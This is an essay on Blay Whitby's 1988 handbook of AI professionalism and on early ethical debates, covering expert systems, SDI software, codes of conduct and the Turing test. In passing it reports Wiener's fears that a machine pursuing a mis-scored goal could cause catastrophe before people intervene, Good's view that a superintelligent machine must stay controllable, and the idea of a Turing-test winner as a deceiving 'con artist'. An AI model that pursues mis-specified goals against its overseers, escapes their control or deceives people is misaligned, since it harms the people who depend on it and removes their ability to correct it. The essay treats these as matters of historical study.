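# Blay Whitby's "Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism" (1988) and early ethics for AI practitioners

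## AI research and its critics before 1988

*Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* is a 194-page book by the British philosopher Blay Whitby about the responsibilities of AI practitioners, the people who research, build or sell AI systems. Ellis Horwood, a publisher in Chichester, published it in 1988. It covers military funding, law, the workplace and a code of professional conduct. Whitby graduated from Oxford in 1974. Richard Ennals (1989), in *Book Reviews*, traced his outlook to his training in philosophy, his time in the Royal Air Force and in industry, and his work as a researcher and research manager at the SEAKE Centre of Brighton Polytechnic.

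### Expert systems

AI in the 1980s was a commercial product as well as a research subject, and the main product was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to give advice or reach decisions. To build one, a programmer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's practice as a list of if-then rules, and added a general program that worked through the rules for each new case. A bank's lending adviser, cut down to three rules, might look like this:

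1. If the applicant has held the present job for less than a year, then the income is uncertain.
2. If the income is uncertain and the loan exceeds half a year's pay, then the risk is high.
3. If the risk is high, then refuse the loan.

Suppose a woman eight months into a job paying £10,000 a year asks for £6,000. Rule 1 classes her income as uncertain. Because the loan is above £5,000, rule 2 then classes the risk as high, and rule 3 rejects the application. If she asks why, an explanation facility, the part of an expert system that shows the user which rules led to its answer, would list the three rules and the facts that triggered them. With the facility switched off, she and the clerk would see only the refusal. Once she had seen the rules, she could reply that she had spent the previous six years in the same trade, and the clerk might decide that rule 1 was a poor rule for her case.

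Working systems had far more rules but followed the same principle. In *Social Implications of Intelligent Machines*, the University of Sussex philosopher Margaret Boden (1977) gave engineers an early account of one such system, MYCIN. It advised doctors on infectious diseases in typed conversations of about twenty minutes and agreed with a human expert in 75% of cases. A doctor could inspect its reasoning and reject the advice if they disagreed with a step. MYCIN was not yet used on hospital wards when Boden wrote. By 1985, expert systems had a wider range of uses. At a conference in Long Beach that spring, speakers presented systems for Space Shuttle cabling and for handling materials, and one discussed whether AI in medicine could be profitable, according to a list of talks in Computers and People (1985). *Mind Games*, an article on commercial systems, adds insurance underwriting, investment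 analysis and fault-finding in locomotives and jet engines.

Sellers were not obliged to leave the explanations switched on. Ennals wanted a professional handbook to work through hard cases, including that of financial institutions making vast profits by disabling the full explanation system for ordinary users.

### Early warnings

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was one of the first critics of AI, and he worried chiefly about its speed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. Draughts programs of the day could learn to beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. People might in principle understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps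 only after it had finished, too late to prevent damage. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He argued that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure at the outset that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

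Wiener applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the launch of missiles. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

The British statistician I. J. Good is often placed beside Wiener, although his tone was much more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence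 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Wiener had already given a reason to doubt that this condition would hold. He wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

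Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written the early conversational program ELIZA, objected to giving computers certain human tasks, even if the machines never got out of hand. He made this case in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed harshly. Weizenbaum (1976) restated it in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but argued that because it learns about the world through experiences unlike a person's, its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. *Judging Computation* reproduces a passage in which he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, then added: "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks."

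McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the treatment does. He feared that patients treated by a program would come to see themselves as objects. This was partly a prediction, and the little evidence then available did not all support it. Boden reported that people questioned by a simple program for diagnosing peptic ulcers often preferred it to a doctor and described it as friendlier and more polite. But diagnosing an ulcer is very different from treating a neurosis, and liking the program does not show that it left people's view of themselves unchanged.

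Boden shared Weizenbaum's interest in self-image but saw a different problem. Many people assume that if the mind is a mechanism, then responsibility and purpose are illusions. She thought this assumption was false but could still have real effects, because people who believe that scientists regard them as clockwork may stop acting as responsible agents, and a democracy relies on citizens who act responsibly. She wanted AI researchers to explain that mechanism and human purpose are compatible, and to write programs accordingly.

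Some of Boden's advice was technical. She wanted programmers to comment their code generously and build it in separable modules, so that someone else could see what it was doing and stop it. She also advised them to be wary of languages such as PLANNER, which let a program try any routine whose label matches the current goal. Given the goal of quieting a baby, such a program might select a hitting routine, because the information that hitting hurts could be stored inside that routine and be unavailable until the program ran it. Boden also wanted programmers to use "plausibility tricks" sparingly, if at all. Her example was teaching programs that addressed children by their first names. She thought users should be told plainly that they may question a program's data and reasoning. She held that the profession as a social institution, rather than isolated individuals, had to address these matters.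 Of the early critics, she came closest to providing a list of duties for AI practitioners.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Michael LaChat (1986), who taught at a Methodist seminary in Ohio, asked whether it is morally acceptable to build a machine that is a person. He complained that earlier writers had considered only what AI might do to society and had ignored how researchers might treat the AI. He thought such a machine was possible in principle, and proposed using Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game to decide whether a given machine was a person. In the game, later known as the Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in typed conversation.

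LaChat then argued from medical ethics. Since the Nazi atrocities, codes of medical research have weighed harm to the subject more heavily than benefit to society, and they have presumed against experiments that do the subject no good. Building a person cannot be treatment, because there is no patient before the experiment. LaChat considered the reply that having a child is also an experiment on someone who does not yet exist, but rejected the comparison for two reasons. Long experience of human birth has taught parents and doctors how to avoid harm, whereas AI researchers have almost no precedents. The species also needs children to survive but does not need artificial persons. He concluded that the project is "prima facie immoral", meaning wrong unless some stronger consideration outweighs the objection. It might become legitimate if the builders could guarantee in advance the conditions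 of a sound birth and the rights that human persons have, and he went through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to see what that would involve. Freedom from slavery posed a difficulty, because people want robots to work for them. LaChat admitted that the discussion was somewhat silly, as the machines of 1986 were not even babies. He raised the question early because consciousness might appear unexpectedly in a complex system, and by then it would be too late to ask.

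### The dispute over military computing

Apart from Boden's programming advice, these five authors offered little practical guidance to an employee writing rules for an insurer at the end of 1986. Military funding raised a question that such an employee had to answer. Weizenbaum had touched on it in 1976, when he objected that the chief sponsor of speech recognition research saw the work as a step towards an automated battlefield. In the autumn of 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, announced its Strategic Computing plan, a five-year, $600 million programme with expert systems as a major part. DARPA proposed self-driving vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy that would forecast events and suggest courses of action. It also intended to tie research goals and timetables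 closely to military needs.

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman assessed the plan for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association of computer scientists, which published their text in February 1985. Computers and People reprinted it a few months later. They said that they objected not to military projects as such but to DARPA's hope for reliable automatic decisions in circumstances where neither computers nor people might be able to make them. They pointed to missile warning systems, which had raised alarms over a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had mounted on the wrong drive. Each time, people with common sense had had enough time to step in. DARPA wanted to rely on machines where there would not be enough time for that. Common sense draws on background knowledge that nobody can list beforehand,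 and the expert systems of the day had less of it than a small child.

Ornstein and colleagues put part of the blame on their own field. They argued that AI researchers had promised too much to get research money, and when their programs failed to "reason" or "understand", had tended to redefine those words to fit what the programs did. Officials then took the words literally. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, DARPA's director answered a question about a mistaken presidential decision by suggesting that technology might make such a mistake impossible.

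The hearing concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan had announced in 1983. Ralston (1988), in *Star Wars*, quotes a report in *Science* that the system might need as many as 100 million lines of error-free code. In May 1985 the SDI Organization asked David Parnas, a software specialist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join an advisory panel on battle management computing. Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, recalled that the fee was $1,000 a day. He did not oppose defence work and was a consultant to the US Office of Naval Research, but he resigned from the panel on 28 June. With his letter he sent the eight short essays on which Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, is based. Two weeks later Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported the resignation in the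 *New York Times*.

Parnas's technical case rested largely on testing. Programmers make large software dependable by running it under real conditions, seeing where it fails and repairing it. Nobody could rehearse a full-scale nuclear attack, and an actual one would leave no time for repairs, so the system would have to work the first time it was needed. According to the summary in *Code Read 7* (2007), Parnas argued in one of the essays that AI would not rescue the project. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported that he told a congressional committee in December that the United States could never have confidence in the software, which would be open to catastrophic failure. A missile shield might have worked by luck, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would, which is a narrower claim than the newspaper headlines suggest.

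Other experts disagreed with Parnas and CPSR. In *Computing for SDI*, notes from July 1985, McCarthy (1985) replied that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is fair, but verification shows only that a program meets its written specification, and somebody would still have had to specify an attack that the other side could redesign. In a draft letter, McCarthy (1985) also accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. The Eastport Study Group (1986), the official panel on the same computing problem, also took a more favourable view than Parnas.

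The quarrel was therefore about conduct as well as software. McCarthy charged the critics with misusing their authority as experts. Parnas thought the experts who stayed were misusing theirs. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said that the public was being misled and that he had not wanted to take part in a fraud. He subtitled his later account of the affair "A Violation of Professional Responsibility".

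British researchers faced the same choice once SDI money became available to them. Groups called Computing and Social Responsibility had started in Edinburgh in 1984 and at Imperial College and Sussex University in 1985. In December 1985 the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, held a meeting on the professional aspects of taking part in SDI. Boden chaired it, and the speakers included Ennals and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams. More meetings followed, several held jointly with the Institute of Physics.

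Ennals dates a split among British AI professionals to that year. In one camp, professional ethics could serve as a "smokescreen", because a person who kept to the profession's rules need not examine his own actions or accept personal responsibility for them. The other camp held that professionals have duties on top of those of any citizen. A researcher in the first camp who received an SDI contract could ask only whether the work was lawful and within the profession's accepted standards. One in the second would have to decide as a citizen whether the project was right, and then, as someone able to judge the technology, whether the public was hearing the truth about it. Ennals was a party to the dispute, having published a book in 1986 against British participation in SDI that he called polemical and partisan. Members of the first camp would probably not have described their own position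 as a smokescreen.

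## The 1988 book on professional conduct and misuse

Whitby's book came out three years after British researchers split over SDI money. He published a short companion article on professionalism the same year. The evidence for the book's contents comes from a trade annotation, library records, Ennals's review, the companion article's abstract and references, and Whitby's own later citations.

### Four subjects

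The Book News annotation that booksellers carry for Whitby's *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* (1988) lists four controversial subjects: the effects of military funding, legal aspects of AI, the effect of AI in the workplace, and a code of professional conduct for AI practitioners. Texas A&M University's library catalogued the book as an illustrated volume with indexes and a seven-page bibliography, in a series on the foundations and concepts of AI. It cost £29.95 in Britain, and the American edition, dated July 1988, cost $52.95.

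Whitby had already published an article with Masoud Yazdani in 1987 on how AI might contribute to accidental nuclear war. The SDI dispute was largely about whether one system could work, but a researcher might have doubts about military funding even for a feasible project, because whoever pays for research influences what people study.

Expert systems complicated the legal questions because several people contributed to each piece of advice. If a system recommended the wrong drug, the specialist who supplied the rule, the programmer who encoded it, the company that sold the program and the doctor who acted on the output could each blame one of the others. The same technology let an employer keep a specialist's rules after the specialist had left, or give them to a lower-paid clerk. Neither Book News nor Ennals reported what Whitby concluded about these issues.

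The code is the most puzzling of the four subjects. Book News called it "the Code for Professional Conduct for AI workers", and the capitals and definite article suggest that Whitby had either drafted a code or examined a particular one. Yet Ennals did not mention a code in his review, which would be odd if the book had set one out in full. The book also covered at least one subject that Book News left out. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, cited his 1988 work for the argument that imitating people is unlikely to lead to profitable or safe applications, and for a comparison between AI and artificial flight.

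### Who should write the code

The companion article, *Professionalism and AI* (Whitby, 1988), was a seven-page opinion piece in *Artificial Intelligence Review*. Whitby expected professional standards to be difficult to establish in AI, but he also expected pressure from various directions to produce codes anyway, because people would want proof that AI work was being done responsibly. He thought such codes would be largely worthless unless people working at the "sharp end" of AI wrote them. On this view, practitioners who ignored the matter would end up with bad codes, so he called on everyone in AI to take professionalism seriously at once.

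He had good reason to expect difficulty. The Online Ethics Center describes professions as occupations with specialised training, often a postgraduate degree, systematic research and continuing education. AI in 1988 had the research, but nobody needed a particular degree or a licence to build an expert system, and many of the builders came from outside AI. Rosenberg's University of British Columbia report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), described how companies bought "shells", ready-made reasoning programs with no rules in them, and had their own specialists and programmers fill in the rules. Rosenberg classed this work as usually outside AI. A code for AI practitioners might therefore never have reached the person who wrote the rules for a bank's lending adviser system. Ennals asked whether AI was a coherent profession or a chance collection of individuals who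 shared a technology and used it for different purposes.

One reply is that a code can help to create a profession. *Codes of Ethics*, a textbook appendix, summarises the rules of three American computing and engineering bodies, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The preamble to the ACM's canons ties public recognition of professional status partly to following a recognised code. But a code also needs enforcement. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain that self-regulation depends on ways to deter bad conduct, and that professional associations traditionally combined a code with an ethics review board. A computing society could expel a programmer but, unlike a medical regulator that strikes off a doctor, could not stop them from practising.

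Whitby's prediction that codes would come was safer, because computing already had them. ACM had issued guidelines in 1966 and a code in 1972. The British Computer Society also had a code of conduct and a code of practice by 1972, according to BCS's *Who we are*. An AI practitioner who belonged to either body was already under a code when Whitby wrote. His article cites neither society's code among its six references, nor any other code, although he listed both societies' codes in *Ethical AI* (1991). The references include a 1985 conference paper by Bundy and Clutterbuck on raising the standard of AI products and an essay by Narayanan called "Why AI cannot be wrong", so Whitby may have been thinking of the quality of AI work as much as its ethics.

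AI companies also faced commercial pressure. Rosenberg noted a newspaper report that several leading AI companies had lost money and laid off staff in 1987. Customers of a troubled industry might well ask for assurances, but a company under pressure to demonstrate responsibility may settle for looking responsible. The University of Oxford's *Professional codes of ethics* similarly warns that in professions generally, codes that the public can see may lapse into "mere window dressing".

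The claim about the sharp end is the most interesting and the most doubtful. One point in its favour is that practitioners know what choices the work really involves. The ACM canons told members to design systems that adequately perform their intended functions and satisfy the employer's or client's operational needs. A lending program with its explanations switched off could meet both requirements. Somebody who had built such a program would be more likely to realise that the explanations could be switched off, and to write a rule about it.

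However, a profession that writes its own rules may write them to protect itself. Anderson and colleagues say that professional associations have historically used codes to establish their status and to persuade the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. Traces of this motive include a call in the ACM canons for members to increase the prestige of the profession as well as its competence. The University of Cape Town's *BCS Codes of Conduct and Practice* (2010) reproduces an older wording of the British code, under which members had to avoid any action that would harm the profession's good standing. A member who told a newspaper about a colleague's dishonesty might be accused of breaking that rule. AI practitioners also drew their salaries from the companies and departments that a strict code would have restrained.

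This objection shows that involving practitioners is not sufficient for a useful code, but Whitby claimed only that it is necessary, and a committee of programmers could still include borrowers, patients and lawyers. "Largely worthless" also looks too strong, since Boden was a philosopher and her 1977 advice about commented, modular programs was practical enough for a programmer to follow immediately.

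### The reviews

Ennals wrote the fuller of the two known reviews. In *Book Reviews* he called Whitby's book a valuable contribution and compared it with two earlier books on AI and the military. Ennals's own book on SDI had been part of the campaign, and a 1987 collection edited by Allan Din had concentrated on technical issues. He found Whitby's "more detached, tentative and philosophical". Ennals thought its strength was the range of questions it set out for a concerned AI professional. He also praised its calm analysis and well-referenced use of a large literature, and said its detachment helped Whitby consider different viewpoints.

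Ennals was less happy with the title. He thought the book was "somewhat misleadingly described as a handbook", because it could not prepare a reader for the moral and professional decisions that might arise within weeks of graduation. This did not surprise him, given how complex the issues were, and he did not want an "ethical cookbook". But he felt the book lacked direct involvement in clearly documented cases, and wrote that a future handbook would have to follow some hard cases through.

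Ennals also complained that Whitby offered no alternative to the work he questioned. Ennals believed that dissenters need to show their colleagues another respectable kind of AI work, at least as a prototype with practical examples. Otherwise people might reject valid research along with the commercial hype. This is a lot to ask of a book about conduct. Ennals admitted that the people dissenters criticise control most of the funding, and that four collections of case studies, including one he had co-edited, had not produced an alternative either. His complaint about cases is stronger, since a reader who buys a handbook can reasonably expect to see how its principles apply.

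Ennals spent much of the review on his own questions, which are not evidence of what the book contains. Several concerned money and secrecy. He asked whether the limits that industrial contracts place on publication differ in kind from those in military contracts. He also asked how anyone could separate military from civil funding when most British electronics companies made their profits from work for the Ministry of Defence. This complicates any simple rule against military money, because a researcher could turn down a defence grant, join a civil project at an electronics firm, and still be supported by defence contracts.

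Other questions were angrier. Ennals asked whether researchers who sell their thoughts to a client, and may no longer develop them freely, take part in "intellectual prostitution". He compared British security classification, which officials imposed in advance, with the American practice of imposing it afterwards. He complained that the British government did not care to explain its workings to citizens. He also asked how researchers should respond when it discarded their results and withdrew their funding without giving reasons, and whether they could then be anything other than dissidents. These passages read as the grievances of a man who had been through such disputes, and they help to explain why Whitby's detachment both impressed and frustrated him.

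Ennals proposed more concrete hard cases. In one, an AI professional discovers financial malpractice at a defence contractor. In others, a medical expert system proves defective and somebody has to take the blame, managers introduce automation so badly that skilled workers lose their skills, or a team building a decision-support program finds that the institution has been discriminating. He also mentioned governments that use official secrecy to hide mistakes, the effect on family life of automating divorce law, and foreign powers that extend their legal reach through hardware that other countries depend on. Most of these fall under the book's subjects of military funding, law and the workplace, so Ennals objected more to how Whitby treated his subjects than to which ones he chose.

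The other review, Owen's *Artificial Intelligence* (1989), was a brief notice in the journal *Robotica*. Owen wrote from SciTec Ltd, a company in Bletchley. According to researchr's contents list for *Robotica*, the review shared page 267 with three more of his, on computer-aided design, tiny motors for robots, and productivity. He reviewed twelve books in that issue, nearly all of them on engineering and manufacturing, which suggests that Whitby's book reached at least some engineers, though as one title in a large batch.

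### The disabled explanation facility

Ennals covered the case of the disabled explanation facility in only one clause. The following illustration of it is not from the book, and its figures are invented.

A savings firm uses an expert system to recommend investment plans. Two of its plans suit most customers equally well, but plan A charges 1% a year and plan B charges 3%. One of the system's rules is to recommend plan B if both plans suit the customer. On an investment of £5,000, the firm earns £150 a year from plan B and £50 from plan A. With 10,000 such customers, the rule is worth an extra £1 million a year if everyone takes the advice. Any customer who used the explanation facility would see the rule, and might then ask for plan A. If half the customers did so, the firm would lose £500,000 a year. A manager tells a programmer to switch the facility off for customers and leave it on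 for staff.

The program makes no false statement, because plan B does suit the customer. This makes the case hard for a code that only forbids lying. The American codes summarised in *Codes of Ethics* give the programmer mixed guidance:

- The ACM canons told her to act faithfully for her employer, and only to "consider" the general welfare of the public. They encouraged her to oppose deceptive statements about information processing, but the manager could reply that nobody had made a statement.
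- The Data Processing Management Association listed duties to management, fellow members, society, the employer and the country, without ranking them. She had to guard her employer's interests and also to advise the employer honestly.
- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made loyalty to the employer conditional on the rest of its code, which required members to protect public welfare and speak out against abuses. She could refuse under this code, if she was sure that overcharging counted as an abuse.

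The older British wording that the University of Cape Town reproduces comes much closer to an answer. Members must not withhold information on the capabilities of systems, or take advantage of other people's lack of knowledge or inexperience. The firm's plan does that to its customers. If a manager overrules a member's professional judgment, the member must point out the likely consequences. The wording is itself undated, so it may not be the text that bound members in 1988.

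A code written by people who build expert systems could go further. It might forbid practitioners to disable an explanation facility for the person whose money is at stake unless that person knows that the facility exists and why it is off. The programmer could not then make the change quietly, and she could show the rule to her manager, who would have to dispute a published standard and not just her opinion. The drafters would need some exceptions, because a bank that reveals every rule for detecting fraud teaches thieves how to avoid detection. They would also have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation, since a list of two hundred rules would explain nothing to most customers. Practitioners' experience would help with that decision.

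The code would leave her with the hardest decisions. If the manager listens to her but repeats the instruction, she can obey, refuse or resign. If she resigns, a colleague who belongs to no professional society may make the change in an afternoon. Telling a newspaper would conflict with another clause of the British wording, which forbids members to disclose an employer's confidential information without written permission or a court's direction. She cannot work out from any clause how much to risk for 10,000 strangers who are each losing £100 a year, or whether she should feel differently if they were losing their homes. If she instead worked for the company that sold the system, and the savings firm had flipped the switch itself after delivery, she would have to ask whether she should have built the switch.

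### Misuse in Rosenberg's report

In the savings firm, the misuse is hiding something. Richard Rosenberg, a computer scientist writing in September 1988, had a much broader notion of misuse. He looked at expert systems, computer vision, robots and programs that process ordinary language, and often worried about systems that do exactly what their buyers want.

Rosenberg feared that people would mistake an expert system's formal version of a subject for the whole subject. Many areas of life have no agreed view, and he thought that the rapid spread of these programs might reduce diversity and impose "the equivalent of a state religion". Officials already defended their decisions by claiming that the computer was infallible, and expert systems would make that claim more convincing. An explanation facility would not solve this problem. If every lender bought the same rules, an applicant eight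 months into a job would be refused everywhere for the same reason, even if each system explained the refusal fully and accurately.

Rosenberg conceded that some of these fears might seem extreme. He took the programs' benefits seriously, including giving quick access to specialist knowledge in a poisoning case or a remote place, and preserving a skilled doctor's knowledge for later generations. His concern began when the programs spread from emergencies to more routine matters.

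Privacy was a major subject of Rosenberg's report, but Book News did not list it among Whitby's subjects. Government agencies were already comparing files to find people who had, for example, sold land at a profit while drawing unemployment insurance. Rosenberg objected that such searches presume guilt, and he expected AI to encourage more of them. He recalled Weizenbaum's warning that machines that could understand speech would make telephone tapping cheap, because no one would have to listen to every call. AI researchers had derided that warning, but Rosenberg thought the underlying issue remained: police and military agencies welcomed AI research.

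He also thought it dangerous to sell or install a system too early. A program that accepts questions in English seems to understand them, so users will credit it with abilities its designers never intended. He quoted the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who held that such programs were safe only for fairly harmless jobs, such as looking up information, and should not control other systems.

Rosenberg and Whitby both gave practitioners a duty. Whitby wanted them to write codes, while Rosenberg wanted a major programme of study and researchers who would speak "openly and forcefully" about their work. Rosenberg argued that AI might change society so much that its researchers had to start a public debate, in answer to those who say that professionals owe their duty to clients and should keep their opinions private. His advice is easier for a professor to follow than for an employee, since the programmer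 at the savings firm could talk in public about expert systems in general but could hardly describe the one she had built without breaking her employer's confidence.

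## Whitby's case against overselling AI and imitating people

Rosenberg's fear that users would credit programs with abilities they lacked was part of a wider worry in the 1980s about overclaiming, which means saying that an AI system or the field can do more than the evidence shows. Researchers discussed it openly in a panel at their 1984 American conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published version of that panel. Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case, DARPA's Strategic Computing plan would collapse within five years, companies would lose interest and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this an "AI Winter", though McDermott thought it unlikely.

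His Yale colleague Roger Schank described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert system companies and believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. Schank accepted some of the blame too. Ten years earlier, a colleague had warned him that he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years, but he had not done so. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer, and told the panel that the people running the government's AI programmes were level-headed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, put some of the blame on the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems", which they thought had a "flamboyant quality" that encouraged unrealistic expectations.

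### A trade association for AI companies

Whitby's 1988 article on professionalism cites Weizenbaum's 1976 book and an essay by Sharkey and Brown on why AI needs an empirical foundation. The most practical work it cites is *Raising the Standards of AI Products*, a 1985 conference paper by Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh and Richard Clutterbuck of the University of Sussex. They argued that an honest failure would do AI little lasting harm, because every technology has limits. They feared "charlatans and incompetents" who would use the fashion for AI to sell useless products. Customers might then decide that the whole field was a confidence trick, and careful companies and university groups would suffer too. Bundy and Clutterbuck also thought society had a right to protection from harmful products, and gave the extreme example of a company claiming to have built a reliable system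 for launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack.

University researchers had peer review to catch bad work, but companies had no equivalent. Bundy and Clutterbuck proposed an international association of AI companies that would hear complaints against its members. A panel could reprimand a company publicly, order it to pay compensation or expel it. An expelled company could keep trading but could no longer advertise its membership. The association's code would apply to firms, unlike the computing societies' codes, which applied to individual members.

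Under the draft code, sellers were to describe a product's abilities and limits as accurately as they could, allowing for what the customer was likely to expect. They were to disclose known bugs and the consequences of failure, the skill the user would need, and the costs of equipment and maintenance. Under the eighth and last point, they were also to describe any social, economic or legal implications they could assess. Bundy and Clutterbuck were unsure whether this point was practical, and did not want the association to judge anyone's politics. They compared the point to the notices about copyright law above the photocopiers at Sussex.

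They admitted that the code would be hard to apply, and an invented case shows why. A company sells a program that "understands English" and answers questions about a customer database. In the demonstration it answers "Which customers in Leeds owe more than £500?" and the same question about Bradford. Back at the office, the buyer types "Who in Leeds is behind with their payments?" and gets no answer. The seller can reply that the program does understand English, just not all of it. Under the code the seller should have listed the kinds of sentence the program could not handle, but might object that such a list would show competitors how the program worked.

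Bundy and Clutterbuck did not think anyone could write precise rules for such cases in advance. They wanted the panel to ask what a reasonable seller would have done, and to let its decisions build up into something like case law. To save money, the panel would investigate only after a complaint, so customers would have to prove their case. This was less unfair in 1985 than it sounds, because most buyers of AI products were AI practitioners themselves. It would have suited the savers and borrowers affected by an expert system much less well, although members of the public with a legitimate interest could complain. The association might also have protected its members from their customers. Bundy and Clutterbuck expected rival associations to guard against this, but admitted that too many would confuse buyers. They also regretted that their scheme left out the military.

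### Aircraft and birds

A program that converses like a person is especially easy to oversell, because buyers assume it has a person's other abilities. Whitby had a more basic objection to such programs, which he explained by comparing AI to flight.

The comparison began as a reply to the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for choosing which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside receive sensible answers, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that the physical powers of the brain matter too. He later mocked the opposite view by saying it would allow a machine made of old beer cans to have a mind.

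Masoud Yazdani and Whitby answered Searle in a 1987 article, "Artificial intelligence: building birds out of beer cans". They compared intelligent objects to flying objects and proposed to model AI on aerodynamics, defining it as a search for general laws of intelligence that apply to both people and machines. An aeroplane flies without feathers because the same laws govern its wings and a gull's. If intelligence has such laws, a mind may not need a brain. Searle could reply that anyone can see an aeroplane leave the ground, whereas the two sides disagree about whether the man in the room, or the room as a whole, has understood anything. The comparison is therefore more useful as advice on how to do research than as proof that machines can think.

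Whitby later wrote that his 1988 book developed the same analogy, and referred readers to pages 11 to 23 and chapter 2. He gave the history behind it in his paper on the Turing test, presented at a colloquium in 1990 and published in 1996. Some pioneers of flight, such as Otto Lilienthal, studied birds closely. In Whitby's account, the Wright brothers succeeded because they experimented carefully, examined other people's failures and saw that a pilot has to control an aircraft as well as get it into the air. People then learned about birds from aircraft. Many biologists had believed that soaring birds rose because the sun heated the air in their hollow bones, until a glider pilot climbed on a current of warm air in 1928. Engineers still had no practical aircraft with flapping wings, but Whitby did not think this mattered.

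Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, made much the same argument in 1995 without citing Whitby. They compared disguising a computer's inhuman talents to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They also pointed out that engineers discovered the aerofoil, the basic shape of a wing, by experimenting with artificial flyers, and only afterwards recognised it in the much more complicated wing of a gull. But they weakened the case by conceding that when people knew almost nothing about flight, it was sensible to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts mattered. Whitby thought that people knew "so very little" about human intelligence, so by the same reasoning copying it might have been a sensible way to start.

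The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992) used flight to support the opposite conclusion. He compared building a machine that can do everything a person can do, indistinguishably, to building a plane that can fly, and held that nothing short of complete success would meet either goal. Harnad took flying to correspond to the full range of human performance, whereas Whitby took it to correspond to intelligence in general, of which humans are one example, as birds are one example of flight. Whitby's version needs a measure of success that doesn't refer to people. Aircraft designers could measure lift and distance, but Whitby admitted that AI had no comparable definition of intelligence yet. He came closest to one by suggesting that an intelligent entity must be able to form clear goals.

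### Statues and tools

Whitby's detailed reasons for doubting that imitation would lead to profitable or safe applications come from the 1990s paper, and he may have put some of them differently in the 1988 book.

One reason was commercial. Customers adopt a new technology quickly if it does something that existing technology does badly, and slowly if it is only slightly better. The world already has plenty of human intelligence, so Whitby thought that even an amateur salesman would steer researchers towards something else. He called a program built to resemble a person an "intellectual statue", and thought people needed intellectual tools instead. A good AI product might let its user achieve much more, as a workbench does, or run unnoticed in the background.

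He also thought the Turing test was a poor guide for researchers. It was all or nothing, so researchers could not tell whether they were halfway there, and it did not directly show them how to succeed. It also rewarded the wrong skill, since Weizenbaum's ELIZA had fooled some people without being closer to intelligence than more sophisticated programs. Whitby classed such work as research into producing illusions in human beings. Hayes and Ford went further and said the winner would be an "artificial con artist", because it would have to hide any inhuman talent and persuade the judge that its human rival was the machine.

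Whitby did not blame Turing for this. He read the 1950 paper as an exploration of how people would react to a machine that played the imitation game well, and thought that later readers had turned the game into a test. *Turing Test*, a 2000 survey by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, highlights another part of Turing's paper that became important later, where he allowed that engineers might build a successful machine by experiment and be unable to explain how it worked. Whitby thought it was a mistake to assume that anyone could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence.

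Turing had expected computers to fool an interrogator 30% of the time by the end of the century. Forty-five years after Turing's paper, Whitby ended by predicting that this would not happen and that success in the game would "probably never be achieved". He was particularly cynical about the idea that success might simply emerge in computers with enough memory and speed.

### The machines that passed

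The forecast held up for a long time. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, closed in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize for a robust pass, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Then Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing, had passed.

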